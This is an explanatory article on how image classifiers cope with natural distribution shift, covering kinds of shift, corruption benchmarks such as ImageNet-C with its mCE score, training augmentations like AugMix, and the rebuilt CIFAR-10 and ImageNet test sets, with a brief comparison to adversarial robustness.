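# Robustness to natural distribution shift and its relation to adversarial robustness

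## Kinds of distribution shift and how they differ from an attack

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is later used on. A model trained to recognise road signs in summer photographs may do worse in snow, though nobody is trying to fool it. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is the ability to resist such attacks. The same models fail in both ways, and some researchers attribute both failures to the same cause.

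The usual setting is classification. A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as "dog". Its training examples are a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every pairing of input and label. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ, the network's adjustable numbers, that give the lowest average loss on those N examples:

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

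Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. This procedure is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Its sample comes only from P, but once the model is in use, its inputs and labels come from some distribution Q(x, y). If Q differs from P, a low training loss guarantees little about how well the model will do in use.

### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and most of the standard terms for distribution shift describe which factor changed.

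Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). For example, suppose someone trains a dog-breed classifier on daytime photographs and uses it at night. The new photographs are darker, but the relation between a photograph and the breed it shows is the same. Because the rule is unchanged, weighting each training example by Q(x)/P(x) is a principled correction. It makes the kinds of input that are common in the new setting count for more.

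Under **label shift**, the class frequencies change, Q(y) ≠ P(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, Q(x | y) = P(x | y). In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. One January, it suddenly flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia has become more common while looking the same on X-rays. Following earlier work by Schölkopf and colleagues, they add that label shift fits tasks where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, while covariate shift fits tasks where the input causes the label.

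**Concept shift** is a change in the rule relating inputs to labels, Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x), and many definitions add that P(x) stays fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) uses the example of detecting abusive comments. The word "queer" is an insult from some speakers and a reclaimed term from others, so the correct label for the same sentence differs between communities. No method can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind, because the training data don't constrain the new rule.

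**Subpopulation shift** changes each group's share of the data but not the distribution within any group. If P = Σₖ αₖPₖ(x, y), where Pₖ is the distribution within group k and αₖ is its share, then Q = Σₖ βₖPₖ(x, y) with different shares βₖ. For example, a language model that is right 95% of the time on American English and 75% on British English scores 93% on a corpus that is 90% American and 10% British. If its accuracy on each dialect stays the same but the proportions are reversed, it scores 77%.

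These definitions overlap. Label shift, like concept shift, changes P(y | x). For example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than it was before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists P(y | x) as changing under both kinds of shift and distinguishes them by P(x | y), which stays fixed only under label shift.

### A test whose positives stop meaning much

A medical test illustrates label shift. Suppose its sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) are both 90%, and 1,000 people take it, of whom 10% are ill. Of the 100 ill people, 90 test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of the 180 positive results are correct. If prevalence falls to 1% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 9 of the 10 ill people test positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy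 people, so about 8% of the 108 positive results are correct.

The test is as good as before, and its overall accuracy is 90% in both populations. Someone who tracked only its accuracy would miss the change, and would also miss that declaring everybody healthy is right 99% of the time at 1% prevalence.

Label shift is at least tractable. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift a fixed classifier still gives each answer at the same rate within each true class, because the answer depends on the class only through the input. If those rates are known, the new prevalence π follows from the share of positive answers in the new population. When the classifier answers positive for 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, and 10.8% of all its answers are positive, 0.108 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = 1%. Their estimator extends this to many classes by inverting the classifier's confusion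 matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each answer. It needs no labels from the new population, but it fails if the classifier cannot tell some of the classes apart.

Pure label shift is an idealization, because P(x | y) tends to change when prevalence does. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) argue that a test's sensitivity and specificity usually vary with the population, although some medical teaching treats them as stable. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and people near the diagnostic cut-off are the easiest to misclassify. In their hypothetical example, a study comparing hospital patients who have an infection with uninfected controls finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, while a study in the general population finds 72% and 92%. A doctor whose patients have a 10% infection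 rate would take a positive result to mean a 78% chance of infection using the first set of figures and 50% using the second.

### Why the data often cannot say which shift occurred

Suppose a clinic sees the share of positive results fall from 18% to 10.8% and has no confirmed diagnoses yet. Label shift explains this. So does covariate shift, if the clinic assumes instead that a positive result still carries a 50% chance of illness and that only the mix of results has changed. The two readings of the same data come apart badly:

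| Per 1,000 people | Before | After, if label shift | After, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 180 | 108 | 108 |
| People who are ill | 100 | 10 | 65 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 50% | 8% | 50% |
| Wrong results in total | 100 | 100 | 65 |

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. Even exact knowledge of P(x, y) and the new input distribution Q(x) is not enough to determine a classifier's new error rate, unless some assumption about the shift determines Q(y | x). A method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift will therefore be wrong under label shift in cases like this one, and more unlabelled data will not correct it.

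Labels from the new setting help identify the kind of shift, and they tend to show that P(x) and P(y | x) have both changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces a method for splitting a drop in accuracy into parts. The method compares the old and new labelling rules on inputs common to both settings, attributes that difference to P(y | x), and attributes the rest of the drop to P(x). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied it to tabular census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They found 169 pairs of settings with an accuracy drop of more than 8 percentage points, and in 87% of those pairs, the change in P(y | x) accounted for over half of the drop.

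Whether a shift counts as concept shift depends on what x includes. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model trained in California to predict from census answers whether someone earns over $50,000 scored 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, mostly because P(y | x) changed. Adding a census variable on English ability cut the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1, so the difference in P(y | x) came largely from a missing input. Liu and colleagues expect strong shifts of this kind to be rarer for photographs, because people label them by looking at the same input the model gets. That is a reason not to apply findings about images to tabular data, or the reverse.

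If a model is trained on photographs and then tested on pencil sketches, P(y | x) for a sketch has no definite value, because sketches had probability zero under P. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between the old and new labeling rules, is then arbitrary. Their replacement uses optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, to pair old inputs with nearby new ones, and then averages the difference in labels across the pairs. This gives a definite number but requires choosing a measure of distance between inputs.

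### Features, datasets and models

Which shifts hurt a model depends on which features it relies on. A core feature determines the label in every setting under consideration, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car detector, for which the body of the car is a core feature and a highway in the background is a spurious one. ERM has no term that favors either kind. If cars in the training set nearly always stand on highways, a rule that detects asphalt gets a low loss and also does well on any test set drawn from the same source. Such a rule is called a shortcut, and it fails on cars parked on grass. If the two features agree on every training image, the data do not determine which one the model is supposed to detect.

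Most of the experiments use images. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers report accuracy on the validation set because the labels of the official test set are not public. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, so it is practical for training methods that need a lot of computation.

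The models fall into a few families. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets the representation of each patch include information from all the others. Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn to match images to their captions by training on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. CLIP can then classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each category, without training on the labelled dataset in question.

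### Adversarial examples and the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually within a small distance of the original, to make a model get it wrong. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reports that such a change exists for virtually any image that a standard network classifies correctly.

Whether the change δ is "small" depends on the norm used to measure its size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of the image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) by up to about 3% of the brightness range each.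 Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

Random noise of the same length does far less damage. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which scores an image x as w · x, with one weight per pixel value. An attacker who moves x a distance r along w changes the score by r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A random step of the same length is nearly perpendicular to w and typically changes the score by about r‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, that is about 55 times less. Deep networks are not linear, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the same pattern in them, with the boundary between classes far from a typical image in most directions and very close in a few.

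Adversarial training is the standard defence. It replaces each training loss in ERM by the worst loss within the budget:

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a deep network, so an attack called projected gradient descent approximates it. The attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the budget if it has left. The outer step then updates θ on the altered images. Training this way takes several times as much compute as ERM.

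Robustness to distribution shift instead depends on the average of ℓ(θ; x, y) over one distribution Q. Q may be far from P, since a snowy street differs from the same street in summer by far more than 8/255 at most pixels. But nobody chose the snow to exploit this particular network, whereas an attacker makes a very small change chosen to fool it. Neither kind of robustness implies the other. A model could classify every image within ε of every summer photograph correctly and still fail in snow, or it could be reliable in snow even though every picture has an adversarial example close to it.

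Distributionally robust optimization, which Michel reviews, can still treat distribution shift and attacks as one problem. It minimizes the worst average loss over a set of distributions. If the set contains only Q, this is ordinary training for a known shift. If it contains every distribution reachable by moving each input of P by at most ε, it is adversarial training. Michel notes that the set has to cover the distributions the model will meet, without being so wide that no model does well on all of it. An ε-ball around summer photographs contains no snow, so if adversarial training helps in snow, it must be through what the network learns during training, and only experiments can show whether it does.

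Those experiments bear on whether the two failures share causes, such as reliance on the same spurious features. They also bear on whether the remedies conflict, so that a model made robust to small adversarial changes becomes less accurate under natural shifts such as a change in weather, and on whether both kinds of robustness can improve together.

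## Corrupted images and the training augmentations meant to resist them

The easiest way to study distribution shift is to take a test set on which a model does well, damage every photograph in a known way, and measure accuracy again. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added, so the old labels remain valid and nobody has to collect new pictures. This kind of damage, which is not aimed at a particular model, is called corruption. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, from the ordinary ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images.

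### How the benchmarks work

ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions in four families. The noise family consists of Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise (caused by the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, which bit errors can cause). The blur family imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly toward the object. The weather family consists of snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital family consists of changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes at five severities, so the 50,000 validation photographs yield 3.75 million test images. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

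Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions C:

E over c ∼ C of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Here f is the classifier and c(x) is the damaged image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions in ImageNet-C. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one kind of blur often fails on another, so a model trained on the test corruptions would get a score that overstates how well it handles new ones. Researchers may train on other distortions, and the benchmark includes four extra corruptions for tuning.

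### Mean corruption error

Fog usually makes an object harder to recognise than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

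The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates in percent:

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, AlexNet | 44 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 280 |
| Brightness, new model | 24 | 25 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 39 | 154 |
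| Noise, AlexNet | 44 | 70 | 82 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 440 |
| Noise, new model | 24 | 40 | 54 | 74 | 89 | 95 | 352 |

The new model's corruption error is 154/280 = 55% for brightness and 352/440 = 80% for noise, so its mCE is 67.5. This differs from the model's error rate on these damaged images, which is 50.6%.

A model can also get a better mCE just by classifying clean photographs more accurately. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error from every entry first. For brightness that gives (154 − 120)/(280 − 220) = 57%, and for noise (352 − 120)/(440 − 220) = 105%. The new model makes fewer mistakes on noisy images than AlexNet, but noise raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

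The 2019 scores show the same pattern. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7. Its relative mCE was 105, so nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy on clean images. Larger and more densely connected networks improved on both mCE and relative mCE. ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2 and 80.1 respectively, though its clean error was only about three points below ResNet-50's.

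### A 2026 test of CLIP and DINOv2

Those networks are now old, and *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, the latter trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The paper applied nine of the ImageNet-C corruptions at a range of strengths and reported accuracy, so its figures cannot be converted to mCE. CLIP, choosing among ImageNet's categories without further training, fell from 68.4% accuracy to 65.1% under JPEG compression, 66.3% under brightness changes and 59.0% under glass blur. DINOv2, with a classifier trained on top of it, fell from 86.6% to 84.6%, 85.7% and 82.9% under the same corruptions. Averaged over all nine, CLIP lost 4.5 points and DINOv2 lost 1.9.

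These losses are modest. The two models differ in size and in how they were turned into classifiers, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which training method is better. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, so these results don't cover the newest models. Web images are often already compressed or blurred, so these corruptions may not be much of a shift for models trained on them. LAION-C, a later benchmark, uses distortions chosen to be unfamiliar even to such models.

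The same study measured how much damage to an image changes its embedding, the list of numbers that both models produce for classifiers and other programs to use. Liu, Jiang and colleagues computed the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of several damaged versions of each image. The radius is zero if damage leaves the embedding unchanged. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so a line fitted on labelled images can predict accuracy on unlabelled ones from their radius.

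Neither training method was better overall. In models of the same size and architecture, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2, but under defocus blur it was 0.108 and 0.146. Larger DINOv2 models were more stable than smaller ones, while larger CLIP models were mostly less stable.

### Training on noise

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant and consistently helpful approach to corruption robustness.

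The simplest augmentation adds random noise to the training images. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and continued training it with the original labels. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in half of each batch, clipped the result to the valid brightness range, and left the other half unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

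Part of this gain comes from training on Gaussian noise, which is also one of the test corruptions. On the twelve corruptions outside the noise family, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. This smaller gain is more informative because the network had not trained on blur, weather or compression.

The result depends heavily on σ, and the best value was about 0.5, half the brightness range. When Rusak and colleagues drew σ from the five levels used in ImageNet-C, accuracy on corruptions other than noise reached only 45.2%. They point out that one of the earlier studies reporting little or no benefit from noise training used far stronger noise.

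They then trained a small second network to find the kind of random noise that fooled the classifier most, and trained the classifier against it. This raised accuracy on corruptions other than noise a little further, to 47.7%.

Noise training also made the model slightly harder to attack. Its accuracy rose from 18.1% to 28.1% under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. So the two kinds of robustness can improve together, at least against very weak attacks. But in the same study, ImageNet models given standard adversarial training did worse on ImageNet-C than ordinary ones.

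### AugMix

Noise is only one kind of alteration, and networks tend to memorise whichever one they train on. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this by making the alterations as varied as possible while keeping the picture recognisable. They produce each altered copy as follows:

1. Pick between one and three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them in a chain.
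2. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
4. Blend that average with the original image x in a random proportion m.

The result is x′ = m·x + (1 − m) Σᵢ wᵢ chainᵢ(x). Averaging several short chains of operations gives variety while keeping the image close to the original, whereas one long chain can wreck it.

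AugMix also changes the training loss. The model receives the original and two altered copies, and returns a probability for every class each time. If p, p′ and p″ are those three sets of probabilities and M is their average, the loss is

ℓ(p, y) + λ · ⅓ (KL[p ‖ M] + KL[p′ ‖ M] + KL[p″ ‖ M])

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The added term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero only when all three predicted distributions are identical, and λ sets its weight in the loss. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the original and 50% on an altered copy is penalized even if "dog" is its top answer both times.

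Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness. They then measured each component's contribution on CIFAR-10-C with a mid-sized network. Ordinary training gave an error of 26.9%. Most of the improvement came from the simplest part of the method, the varied operations: applying one random chain of them to each image cut the error to 17.0%. Adding the consistency term cut it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%.

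On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. That baseline mCE is worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so gains can be safely compared only within one study. Rusak and colleagues compared AugMix with noise training directly. AugMix was slightly less accurate on ImageNet-C as a whole (48.3% against 49.4%) but more accurate on corruptions outside the noise family (50.4% against 47.1%).

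### Erasing and mixing regions

Other popular augmentations remove or combine parts of images. Cutout blanks out a random region. CutMix fills the region with a piece of another image, and Mixup averages two whole images. Hendrycks and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 and averaged the error rates over four architectures:

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
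| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

All four methods helped slightly on clean images, but Cutout and CutMix made the models a little worse on corrupted ones, possibly because both leave the surviving pixels sharp and clean, so the network never trains on damaged fine detail. Combining methods does not always help. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, the error of their mid-sized network rose from 11.2% to 13.3%.

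### The similarity objection

Excluding the exact test corruptions from training may not be enough to make the test fair. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks with different augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had trained on. Geometric augmentations helped a lot, but colour augmentations did not help. The geometric ones helped because the training procedure overlaid shifted copies of an image, and the result looks like blur.

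To test this more widely, they measured how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They passed clean and altered images through a trained network and represented each alteration by the average change it caused in the last hidden layer. They then measured the distance from the average representation of a corruption to the nearest of 100,000 samples from the augmentation. They used the nearest sample because a network needs only a few examples similar to a corruption to learn to resist it. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

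Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption tended to give lower error on it. The measure failed for some corruptions, including brightness.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were furthest from ImageNet-C by their measure, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripples of a single frequency. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found the new set about as hard as the old one, and fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation did. Among the augmentations they tested were AutoAugment, a set of operations tuned by automatic search, and Patch Gaussian,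 which adds noise to a square patch:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new set of corruptions, chosen to be dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage and AugMix kept more than half. Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent drop, so the new set is not simply harder.

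The objection is strong, but the ten corruptions were picked for being unlike ImageNet-C, so the results on them are more extreme than ten chosen at random would give, and AugMix still helped on them. Broad sets of operations held up better than narrow ones, which makes sense if more variety makes it more likely that something in training resembles the next corruption. Ten is also a small number of corruptions. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruption types like data and holding some back for a final test.

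### A small increase in severity

The mCE adds up errors over five severities, so very different models can get the same score. Error rates of 10, 20, 30, 90 and 100% have the same sum as five error rates of 50%.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, examined each severity separately. They added ten levels of Gaussian noise to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained models with ERM and more than 20 methods designed for distribution shift, using only clean images and images with the weakest noise. The accuracy of a small network trained with ERM was 77.8% at level 4, 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. Each step added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

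A method's advantage at one level of damage also poorly predicted its advantage at the next. Among ResNet-50 models chosen for doing best at level 4, ERM reached 97.4% and a method called spectral decoupling 97.8%, nearly a tie. At level 5 they reached 84.0% and 92.4%, and at level 6, 54.8% and 76.5%. Each figure averages only three models, and the spread at level 6 was wide. But the general pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10 images that Li and colleagues made darker and noisier to imitate low-light photographs, where models that did best under mild damage were often worse than others under stronger damage.

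The models appear to rely on different features. Heat maps of which pixels mattered indicated that an ERM model used small local details of the digits, which noise soon destroys, while a model that coped better with heavy noise relied more on overall shape. Both are nearly perfect on clean digits, so testing on clean digits does not reveal this difference. Larger networks narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Training on heavily damaged images protected against all milder damage in some tasks but reduced accuracy under mild damage in others.

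The images and most of the networks are small, so the drops may not be the same size on ImageNet. They are still a good reason to report accuracy at each severity instead of only the average.

### Several shifts at once

Outside a benchmark, several things usually change together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on such combinations. They varied attributes of the pictures rather than adding corruptions. For example, the training data might be drawn shapes in which every square is red and every heart is blue, while in the test data colour no longer depends on shape and the background has a colour missing from training.

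On the datasets where Jeon and colleagues controlled the shifts, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch averaged 62.4% accuracy. Four simple augmentation methods, including AugMix, averaged 69.8%. Methods that try to remove spurious correlations averaged 64.7%, and methods that look for features that stay stable across settings averaged 60.5%. Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more than any of these, raising the plain ResNet-18 to 81.5%.

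Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentations work best overall on both synthetic and real-world data, but their real-world results are less clear. On wildlife, satellite and tumour images, augmentation averaged 68.3% with pre-trained networks, barely above the 67.8% for more elaborate methods designed to generalise from a single training source. With networks trained from scratch, augmentation averaged 51.2%, below both those methods (53.4%) and the plain ResNet-18 (53.9%).

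The right augmentation also depends on the data. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) tested individual augmentations on several datasets and found none that always gave a strong boost. Changing colours helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from different hospitals. Inverting colours helped on some drawn shapes but hurt on wildlife photographs.

### Whether the damage resembles real damage

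Corrupted images are useful because the type and severity of the damage are known. The clean and corrupted versions show the same dog in the same pose, so if a model recognises the dog only in the clean version, the corruption caused the error. Testing at increasing severity shows how much corruption the model can tolerate. A new set of photographs from a foggy city can't isolate the effect of fog in this way, because the streets, cars and camera differ as well.

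The choice of corruptions is much harder to justify. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but mCE gives all 15 the same weight. Noise therefore makes up a fifth of the score, whether a model will be used with a cheap camera at night or a good one in daylight. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) adds that some corruptions overlap, meaning that networks that resist one tend to resist the other. A benchmark with many overlapping corruptions counts much the same ability several times.

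Even a synthetic corruption named after a real one may imitate it poorly. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud texture laid over a flat photograph, while real fog gets thicker with distance and changes what drivers and pedestrians do. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may explain this conflict too, with gains carrying over only where the real damage looks like the synthetic kind. Their example is a self-driving system that does well on the common benchmarks but fails in glare, which none of the 15 corruptions imitates.

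## New test photographs: repeated collections and deliberately hard ones

Another way to study distribution shift is to collect new photographs instead of altering old ones. This avoids the question of whether artificial changes resemble natural ones, but makes a drop in accuracy harder to explain. Some researchers repeat the collection of an old test set as closely as they can, to see whether models are as accurate on the new photographs. Others look for photographs that are difficult for models.

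### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They were worried about overfitting to the original test sets. For about a decade, researchers had kept whichever designs scored best on the same test images, so some of the apparent progress might have been limited to those images.

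The new CIFAR-10 set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Two of the researchers labelled them, following the instructions given to the original labellers. The new ImageNet set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 candidate photographs and selected the ones that showed a given object, as workers had done for ImageNet.

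Every model did worse on the new sets. The drops were 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
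| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

If the old test set S is a sample from P and the new one S′ is a sample from Q, the drop has three parts:

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(P)] + [acc(P) − acc(Q)] + [acc(Q) − acc(S′)]

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test images, the second is distribution shift, and the third is random sampling error in the new test set. For 10,000 photographs, that sampling error is about one point either way, so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

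We can't separate the first two brackets for a single model, but Recht and colleagues could compare many models. The order of the models hardly changed on the new images, and the better models lost less accuracy. Going from the 110-layer ResNet to the best CIFAR-10 model gains 4.9 points on the old test set and 10.3 on the new one. If overfitting were behind the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of selection on the old images, and some older models should have overtaken them. This is strong evidence against the kind of overfitting that makes progress illusory, but it doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

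The most likely remaining explanation is distribution shift, though the researchers had tried hard to avoid any. They also tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and its accuracy fell about as much as that of ordinary models with the same original accuracy.

### How noisy votes can make a test harder

The shift most likely came from the step in which workers choose photographs. Recht and colleagues recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as showing the object, and built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same Flickr candidates. In the version reported above, they tried to match the selection frequencies of the original photographs, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points when they accepted any photograph that at least 70% of workers had selected, and rose by 2.1 points when they used the ten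 most-selected photographs in each class. All three versions are correctly labelled, but the choice of selection rule changed accuracy by about 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matched version was not as fair as it was meant to be, because only about ten workers judged each photograph and the resulting frequencies were noisy.

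As an invented example, suppose every photograph is either clear or unclear, and each worker selects a clear one with probability 90% and an unclear one with probability 60%. Suppose also that 900 of every 1,000 ImageNet photographs are clear, because they have already been through a selection process, but only 300 of every 1,000 raw Flickr candidates are. Ten workers judge each photograph, and the researchers match ImageNet photographs that got exactly eight votes with Flickr candidates that got exactly eight.

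| Per 1,000 photographs | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with exactly 8 votes | 174 | 58 |
| Unclear, with exactly 8 votes | 12 | 85 |
| Share of the 8-vote photographs that are clear | 94% | 41% |
| Votes expected from new workers | 88% | 72% |

Both groups received 80% of the vote, but most of the eight-vote photographs from Flickr are unclear ones that happened to get more votes than they usually would, while nearly all of those from ImageNet are clear ones that happened to get slightly fewer. A new test set built this way is therefore harder than the old one, and the difference can be detected only by collecting new votes, not by rereading the original ones.

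Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per photograph and measured 85.2% and 80.7%, so ImageNetV2 now appeared clearly harder than ImageNet instead of slightly easier. Both figures are probably higher because the workers were better screened, but the workers did not know which set a photograph came from, so the screening should not favour either. The bias also appears in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause.

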